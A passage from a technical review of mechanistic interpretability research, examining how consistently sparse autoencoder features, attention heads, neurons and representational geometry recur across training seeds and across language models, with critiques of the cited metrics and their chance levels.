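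Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent than these results suggest and that researchers should treat consistency as an essential test. If features change with every run, other researchers can't replicate a circuit built from them, and someone has to relabel the features each time. When a developer publishes features from private data, consistency may also be one of the few signs outsiders can use to judge them. People who steer or ablate "the" feature for a concept already assume that the feature is well defined.

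Their proposed measure matches the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the n pairs:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |aᵢ · bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions of two matched features and the maximum is over all possible matchings. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached 0.80. This doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. A dictionary in which three quarters of the features recur perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.80, and so does one in which every feature has a similarity of 0.8.

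Still, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, a much better result than Paulo and Belrose's on the same model. Pairs with higher similarity also tended to have closer meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10 for 20 matched pairs in each similarity range. The average was 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

Several differences in method favour Song and colleagues' higher figure of 0.80. They used half as many features and compared only decoder directions. They also tried many training settings and kept those with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one.

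The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One possible reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs almost never fired, and these features matched poorly and lowered the average. The studies also used different models and settings, and no direct comparison has resolved the conflict.

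Song and colleagues support their ranking with a theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. It says that if a dictionary never produces the same vector from two different combinations of k active features, there is a set of examples that determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its features. They argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions. But the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, and its set contains k · C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features with two active at a time, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples, while these SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, or that training will find the perfect solution instead of stopping in a local minimum.

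They also ran simulations in which they knew the true features. With 16 true features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered them with a score of 0.97, while standard SAEs scored 0.63. The second number is worse than it looks, because 16 directions are so crowded in eight dimensions that two random dictionaries would score roughly 0.6. (In Pythia's 768 dimensions, random dictionaries would score below 0.2, so this doesn't affect the 0.80.)

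Another simulation is harder to reconcile with their position. When the SAE had 160 features but there were only 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that when an SAE has more features than it needs, different runs can choose different features that all match the true ones well. Low consistency therefore doesn't always mean that the features are wrong.

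Paulo and Belrose instead see an SAE as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a list of the features the model "truly" uses. They hold that there are many good ways to divide it, and that researchers can judge each one by what it helps to explain or predict. Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable to science if its parts are stable, and that anyone who accepts less stability should state how much is enough and measure it.

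Some evidence suggests that more consistent SAEs are not always more useful. Cho and colleagues' SAEs trained on the models' own text were usually less consistent than those trained on web text, but they did better in 12 of 18 text-classification tests. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs were the least consistent of their three types and used the fewest features per token. Choosing the most consistent SAE would have ruled out both, and would also tend to favour small dictionaries regardless of how much detail they lose.

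There is a stronger case for measuring consistency across seeds than for requiring it. Someone who finds a feature that helps to control one model can keep using the same SAE, and it hardly matters whether training with another seed would have produced that feature. The seed matters much more when someone claims to have found all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list them all and so check, for example, that the model will never lie. The absence of a lying feature in one SAE is poor evidence of this, since training with another seed might have produced one.

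## What the features that fail to recur have in common

A feature that appears in only one dictionary could be noise, a real detail that the other runs missed, or one of several good ways to describe the same activity. Training more SAEs would recover missed details but could not determine which of several equally good descriptions to use.

Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these cases apart by training the same SAE 96 times. The features that rarely recurred mostly respond to spelling and have little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, though, these features span much the same part of activation space in every run.

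### How often each feature comes back

The SAEs were TopK SAEs for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers searched the other 95 for a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The feature's estimated reappearance probability is

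p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A feature with a match in 19 of the other SAEs therefore has a reappearance probability of 0.2.

The probabilities have two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0, with a mean of about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They find that 52% of the features are stable and 10% are unstable. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for the same settings, perhaps because it uses fewer SAEs.) The remaining 38% must average about 0.6 to give a mean of 0.75, so many features recur in some runs but not others.

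The mean is also the share of one SAE's features that have a match in a typical other SAE. It is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% for Pythia and 30% for Llama, because those figures come from other models and from dictionaries two and eight times as large. Their matching rule also used encoders as well as decoders, while the 0.75 depends on decoders alone.

The share of features that match across seeds can depend heavily on the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with different seeds. In one setup, 48% of features had a match by decoder alone, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. But Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same set of matched features when they used one-to-one matching.

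The unstable share also varies within the same experiments. In GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Longer training lowered the share up to a point, but about 8% of features at layer 7 of GPT-2 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

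### Rare features that respond to spelling

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. A language model's explanations of the two groups also differ. Among reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appears in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. One typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

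Firing rate is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that firing rate ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 61% of the time in Pythia 70M and 49% in GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%. This is compatible with the difference in average firing rate, because a few very common features can raise an average without changing how typical features rank. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, which may have removed many of the rare unstable ones.

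To test how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the damage from zeroing N random stable features with the damage from zeroing 4N random unstable ones. They measured how well the SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations, and GPT-2's error in predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. On both measures, zeroing the unstable features did little harm, while zeroing a quarter as many stable features did much more.

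The factor of four compensates for unstable features firing less often. Going by the average rates, 4N unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as N stable ones (4 × 0.18 / 0.44), so the stable features' larger effect can't come from firing more often. It may come partly from firing more strongly, which the comparison doesn't control for. Very high average strengths are more common among stable features, and removing a feature that fires twice as strongly adds roughly four times as much squared error.

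The test also averages over all tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 could be essential on that token and still barely change the average. The typical unstable feature therefore contributes little to overall performance, but some may matter a lot on particular inputs.

### The same space with different axes

Two SAEs can have different features and still cover the same activity. Suppose one SAE describes a plane in activation space with two perpendicular features, "east" and "north", and another uses "northeast" and "northwest". If we ignore sign, each feature in one SAE is 45 degrees from each feature in the other, a cosine of about 0.71. The SAEs share no features, but both pairs span the same plane.

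These features would narrowly pass the usual cutoff of 0.7, and a researcher would count them as shared. In a plane, 45 degrees is the worst case, so rotating two perpendicular axes can never bring the best match below 0.71, again ignoring the sign. With more dimensions it can. In a four-dimensional space, a second SAE could use the directions

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

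where the coordinates are the four features of the first SAE. The new directions are also perpendicular and cover the same space, but every match is only 0.5. With 16 dimensions, the best match can be as low as 0.25. All of these features would count as unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this often happens in real SAEs. To see how many dimensions a set of features occupies, they used the effective rank:

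effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of feature directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Features that spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 10. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features.

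The main directions of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as that other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier could also recognize unstable features from their decoder directions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. The classifier did about as well on a dictionary from another seed.

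Unstable features therefore do occupy a recurring region, but it covers more than half of GPT-2's dimensions, making it much larger than the plane in the example. Rotation could produce this result, but so could a limited dictionary size. If the region holds thousands of real spelling features and the dictionary has room for only some of them, each run could learn a different selection from the same region.

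Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours recur more often, although they had expected rotation to make such features unstable. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A random stable feature was more crowded than a random unstable one 82% of the time in Pythia 70M and 70% of the time in GPT-2. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts to which every run devotes features.

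They also checked whether stable features had passed the cutoff only because two different features happened to point in similar directions. Stable features and their matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction. Most matches therefore seem to be real. The check covered only stable features, so it doesn't refute the rotation explanation for unstable ones.

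### An artificial case with known features

To show that a crowded subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the 80 generic features in nearly every run and got their directions almost exactly right. The features the SAEs learned for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

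Rotation within the plane can't explain such a low figure, because if an SAE had spread 20 features around the plane, nearly any direction in it would have had a match within 45 degrees. The learned features probably combined directions in the plane with directions outside it. The subspaces they covered were still clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

The SAEs had also missed information in the data. The researchers took activations in which just one unstable feature was active, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the 20 true features than the learned features were. This method requires knowing the number of true features, so it isn't practical for a language model. But it shows that an unstable feature can be a poor estimate of a real one, even when its subspace recurs.

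### Concepts with more than one good description

Some concepts may have no single correct set of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a curve or surface in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. An SAE can represent the loop with a few features that together span the space around it, but a rotated set of features would span the same space. It can also use features that each respond to one stretch of the loop. Another run could then divide the loop at different points and describe it just as well.

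Bhalla and colleagues argue that this would make dictionaries unstable. Their main experiments compare types of SAE instead of seeds, so they support the geometry more directly than the explanation of instability. All five types tested spread each concept over more features than it needed, and many of those features were partly redundant. When the concept was calendar years, for example, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others fired on years in a particular decade.

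This is a problem for clustering, because features that cover one concept may point in different directions and rarely fire together. The researchers took three features each for days, colours and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate the three concepts. Two measures worked better: the probability that one feature fires when another does, and a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair tends to fire together or apart after accounting for the other features. The test covered only nine features, but a group that covers a whole concept could plausibly recur even if its members do not.

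### Choosing another type of SAE

A training method can make dictionaries agree by finding better features, or by adding a rule that always picks the same one of several possible dictionaries. Fixing the random seed is the extreme case of such a rule, since it makes the dictionaries agree perfectly without improving the features.

The simplest change is to use a different type of SAE. These results are for SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features.

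| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

L1 SAEs were the most stable, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's ranking but not with Song and colleagues'. But the L1 SAE needed 91 active features per token to explain about 86% of the variance, while the TopK SAE needed only 32.

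Jedryszek and Crook kept TopK but added a penalty on the squared weights. In Pythia 70M, the share of active features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty disabled about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features active in one SAE. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test an ordinary SAE of that size.

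### Combining many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from features that had already recurred. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two of four standard tests, one of which measures how well a language model can explain the features, and slightly worse on the other two.

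Pooling filters features and finds no new ones. The pooled features are highly stable partly because recurrence was the criterion for keeping them. Their good reconstruction is more informative, because it means the discarded features were mostly unnecessary for reconstruction. But during the brief training, some of the kept features moved towards less stable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

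*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proposes combining SAEs trained from different starting weights. The simplest version joins their dictionaries, which improves coverage by keeping every feature, without deciding which are better. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has a 99.6% chance of appearing in at least one of eight SAEs, but one with a probability of 0.05 has only a 34% chance, so two ensembles of eight would still differ in their rarest features.

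Lim and colleagues offer a way to select features that takes less compute than training many SAEs. Their classifier uses six statistics from a single run to predict which features other runs would find. In Pythia 70M, it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. It also worked on larger Pythia models and, after the statistics were rescaled, on GPT-2. Like pooling, it selects features for recurrence and not for importance to the model.

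### Tying features to data or to an order

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where features can point. They first use k-means to reduce the training activations to 32,000 centres, C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each feature is a weighted average of centres. The correction Λ lets each feature move slightly away from that average. On the image model DINOv2, matched features had an average similarity of 0.93 across seeds, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and the SAE explained almost the same amount of variance.

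Part of this agreement could come from shared initialization. The centres stay fixed during training, and the published code initializes W as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so two runs with the same centres would begin with identical dictionaries. Recomputing the centres separately for each run would remove this shared starting point.

Some evidence also suggests that the features are better. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether any single feature could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 95% for their method, 81% for TopK and 77% for K-means alone, so the centres by themselves don't explain the improvement. Archetypal features also usually lay closer to the directions that image classifiers use for their classes. The evidence is weaker for text. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with the method on language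 models, and another group could not get it to train stably on either images or text.

Ordering the features can also settle a choice between equally good axes. In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train the first few dictionary features to rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. In the plane, this forces the first feature to point in the direction that explains the most variance, if there is one. But if the model has two equally common features that are 60 degrees apart and never occur together, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and every run could find that direction even though it matches neither feature.

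### Better estimates of feature strengths

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace some of the instability to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, replaces it with a separate optimization for each activation vector x:

minimize ½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

D is the dictionary, a holds the feature strengths and b is a constant vector. The method then re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the penalty, because the penalty shrinks them, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages too much similarity between features that are active together.

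On artificial data, ConSDL found nearly all the true features in 16 settings, including several where ordinary SAEs failed. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This is the best evidence that consistency can indicate better features. But the true features pointed in independent random directions, so the experiment did not include a crowded subspace like the plane with 20 features.

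ConSDL's similarity across seeds averaged 0.84 on two image models and two language models. That is 17.6% above the average of six other methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. Its most informative features were about as useful for classification as those of ordinary SAEs, and training took about ten times as long as for TopK with the largest dictionaries. The similarity score can also be misleading. Removing the penalty on similar features raised the score on one image model from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-duplicates.

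Choi and colleagues also tested whether groups of features recur. They clustered each dictionary's directions with k-means and compared the cluster centres across seeds. A score of 1 means the centres agreed as closely as they did when k-means was rerun on the same dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 with 192 features per cluster, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with three, so large groups recurred more reliably than small ones, at least in their average direction. But two clusters can have similar centres and different members, and features that point the same way do not necessarily belong to the same concept, as the days and colours showed.

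## Heads, neurons and features in models trained again from scratch

When researchers retrain the language model itself instead of an SAE, a cluster from the first model can recur in the second only if the two models have learned something similar. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits, and it can mean at least three things.

| Claim | What must recur | Example |
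|---|---|---|
| Same units | Single heads, neurons or features with nearly the same activity | Each model has one neuron that fires after a comma |
| Same functions | The same computation, perhaps in different units | Each model has a head that attends to the previous token, but in different layers |
| Same geometry | The arrangement of inputs in activation space | "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "tax" in each model |

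Two models could have the same geometry without sharing any units, because rotating all of a layer's activation vectors changes what each unit responds to but preserves the distances between the vectors.

### Matching attention heads across 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether training the same architecture on the same data more than once produces the same attention heads. They trained small GPT-like models in 26 configurations. Of these, 24 cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained each of the 24 with 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two are 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, one per algorithm, each trained with five seeds on 9 billion tokens.

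A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table with one row per token, which gives the share of attention that the token pays to itself and to each earlier token. Since the rows and columns are tokens, patterns from different models are directly comparable. The stability score for a head i in one model, the anchor, takes four steps:

1. Write out the patterns of head i and of a head j in the same layer of a retrained model as two long vectors, and take their cosine similarity on one prompt.
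2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the retrained model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the retrained models.

As a formula, this is

Sᵢ = averageₙ maxⱼ averageₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Bₙⱼ(p))

where Aᵢ(p) is the anchor head's pattern on prompt p and Bₙⱼ(p) is the pattern of head j in retrained model n. If a head's best matches in three retrained models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7.

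The third step is necessary because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. But it uses nearest-neighbour matching, so a layer can score well even if some of its heads have no counterpart of their own.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through, and deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at the same depth, although those in middle layers more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

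### The missing chance level

Bali and colleagues don't report what score heads with unrelated functions would get. It would be above zero, because attention shares are never negative and all patterns have some structure in common. No token can attend to later tokens, so half of every table is empty, and the first token can attend only to itself.

Many heads also send most of their attention to the first token. Suppose two heads each give it 80% and each give the other 20% to a single, different token. The cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, even though the rest of their attention doesn't overlap.

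The chance level also depends on prompt length. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact. But a head that attends only to the current token and a head that spreads its attention evenly over that token and all earlier ones have a similarity of 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Some of the fall would therefore happen even between heads that do different things.

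Choosing the best match raises the score further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the highest of many similarity scores tends to increase with the number of comparisons, even between unrelated representations. They correct for this by shuffling which inputs correspond in the two models and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best match. A high percentile of the shuffled scores, c, becomes the new zero point for the observed score s:

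calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

Calibrating for chance could remove the dip in the middle layers. For example, if an early layer scores 0.95 with a chance level of 0.90, and a middle layer scores 0.70 with a chance level of 0.40, both have a calibrated score of 0.5.

The closest thing to a baseline compares each head with the other heads in the same layer of the same model. Heads resemble each other most in early and late layers and least in the middle, and stability across seeds follows the same pattern. Early heads may therefore match well across seeds partly because almost any head in that layer would be a good match. We can't simply subtract one result from the other, because the comparison within a layer uses the average similarity and the stability score uses the highest. The drop in stability in the middle layers may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

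### Weight decay, the residual stream and important heads

Training with AdamW, which includes weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step), made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. The models' error in predicting text hardly changed. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer configurations. In the 2-layer ones it was always 1 or −1, as it must be with only two data points.

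Weight decay could also raise the score without making the heads' functions more reproducible. Smaller query weights tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble each other. Measuring the chance level separately for Adam and AdamW would show how large this effect is.

The residual stream scored higher than the heads in every comparison. For the stream, Bali and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each model and then compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score. CKA and attention-pattern similarity are on different scales, so the stream's higher scores are not enough to conclude that it is more stable than the heads. CKA also has a chance level above zero, which Gröger and colleagues show rises with the number of dimensions relative to the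 number of samples.

Bali and colleagues ablated each head in an anchor model and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They conclude that in deeper layers, unstable heads matter more than others in the same layer. Their evidence is the correlation within each layer between a head's stability and the damage from ablating it, and they describe these correlations as "small and somewhat noisy". With eight heads per layer, a single layer's correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.71 to be statistically significant. There may be a trend across layers, but the evidence is much weaker than the abstract's unqualified claim suggests.

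Some of the internal differences between small models trained from different seeds may also arise because the models predict different things. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across seeds during training. After an early phase of divergence, the predictions of larger models became more similar again, but those of smaller models never did. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the internals of large models depend on the seed.

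### Universal neurons

The best-known study of single neurons does include a chance level. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models with different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This approximately rotates the activations, so it keeps most of the information but scrambles the individual neurons. The score is

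excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation − best correlation after rotation)

A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.75 in each model and 0.15 after rotation has an excess of 0.6, so it qualifies.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. They were mostly at similar depths in the different models.

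Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through the training of GPT-2 small. Their share rose from 4.7% of neurons a quarter of the way through to 5.7% three quarters of the way through, and over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6.

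Ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than ablating the comparison neurons, which had little effect. The effect of ablating universal neurons was by far the largest in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues describe the comparison group as all non-universal neurons. If so, GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They also call the group "control" neurons, so it may have been a smaller sample.

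Neurons that don't qualify as universal may still share functions with neurons in other models. Suppose one model has a neuron for French text and dates, and another has one for French text and recipes. Both models detect French, but the correlation between the two neurons may be too low to count as a match. Groups of neurons might match where single neurons don't. Nandan and colleagues did not test groups, but they suggest doing so in future work.

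### Features matched between language models

SAEs can separate the several meanings of one neuron, so researchers have also matched features across models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 160M with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads and carries a running state from token to token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

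| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed, same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia's own training seed | 0.76 |
| Architecture (Pythia or Mamba) | 0.74 |

Neurons matched directly between Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

Retraining Pythia lowered the average by only 0.05 compared with retraining the SAE alone, and changing the architecture lowered it by another 0.02. Most of the mismatch between models may therefore come from the SAEs. This is encouraging for universality, but it also means current SAEs can't show precisely how much two models differ.

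More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Both models process the same tokens, so such features could recur even if the models had learned very different things about those tokens. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 were uninterpretable. Each Pythia feature's match was selected from nearly 590,000 Mamba features, but there is no chance level for comparison, as there is for neurons.

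Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features are also arranged similarly. They first paired features by the correlation of their activations. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had nothing in common, and pairs in which several features were matched to the same one. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

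SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) were used to compare the directions of the remaining features. SVCCA searches for linear transformations that make the two sets of directions correlate. RSA is stricter, because it tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. These scores describe only the pairs that survived filtering, which were chosen because they looked alike, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionaries.

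Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features about one concept, which is the closest any of this work comes to testing functional clusters. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. But between two versions of Gemma, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the shuffled score of 0.17. The results suggest that features for emotions have a similar arrangement in the two Pythia models, but not that a clustering algorithm would find the same group in each, because the researchers picked the groups by keywords.

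### The same function in different units

Evidence that the same functions recur across seeds is stronger than evidence that the same units perform them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each. These heads appeared in every model after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott identified these heads by where they attend and did not test their effect on the output.

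Units can also change within one training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that different heads can take over a step of a circuit during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. Similar algorithms and types of component also tended to appear across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In an extreme example, Pythia and Mamba use essentially the same algorithm to continue a repeated sequence, but the two models have no corresponding parts. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, both predict "B". In a transformer such as Pythia, one head adds information about the previous token to each token, and a later head uses it to find what followed "A" last time. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba combines "A" and "B" with a convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens, and stores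 the result in its running state.

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for shared computation in subspaces instead of units. In one experiment, three small transformers learned sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In each model, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations was enough for the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three subspaces were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04, but after a linear transformation their coordinates correlated at about 0.99.

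Each model has to represent only which of four symbols came last. Once all three do, this near-perfect agreement is almost guaranteed, because a linear transformation can map any four points that span three dimensions onto any other four, apart from a shift.

Schiffman found that models trained from different seeds to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 53 all learned to add by rotation, but used different sets of rotations. In another experiment, on six pretrained models from four families, one direction in each model largely controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

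*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies small models and Pythia 70M and proposes as a general rule that features recur across seeds, but only after a rotation of activation space. In a 512-dimensional space, a rotation can map any set of 512 perpendicular directions onto any other such set, except that one direction may end up reversed. A good match is therefore meaningful only for features that were not used to choose the rotation.

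### What survives of the overall geometry

Most evidence on geometry comes from the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on one representation of the world, even if some are trained on images and others on text. After calibrating the similarity measures, Gröger and colleagues found that the convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but inputs that were near neighbours in one model still tended to be near neighbours in another.

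*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confuses whether a measure is local or global with whether it compares connections or distances. The paper's global measure of connections uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. Two models agree if their trees link the same pairs of inputs, whatever the lengths of the links. After calibration, this agreement generally grew with the models' capability, as did agreement on near neighbours. Agreement weakened at both scales when the links also had to have similar lengths.

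The gap between SVCCA and RSA in the Gemma models may have a similar cause, since RSA depends on distances and SVCCA allows linear transformations that change them. But neither Gröger and colleagues nor You and colleagues focus on models that differ only in their seed. The evidence on seeds consists of the CKA scores of the residual stream and a visual comparison in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). That paper reports that maps of how a model's heads relate to different tokens have similar overall shapes across four seeds. Neither the scores nor the visual comparison includes a chance level.

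### One deployed model or models in general

Someone auditing one fixed model may not need its clusters to recur across seeds. If a cluster helps that model produce dangerous advice, the cluster matters even if another seed would not have produced it. The auditor still needs the cluster to be stable across prompts and repeated analyses, because otherwise it may not describe the model well. If the developer trains the model further, the auditor should check the cluster again.

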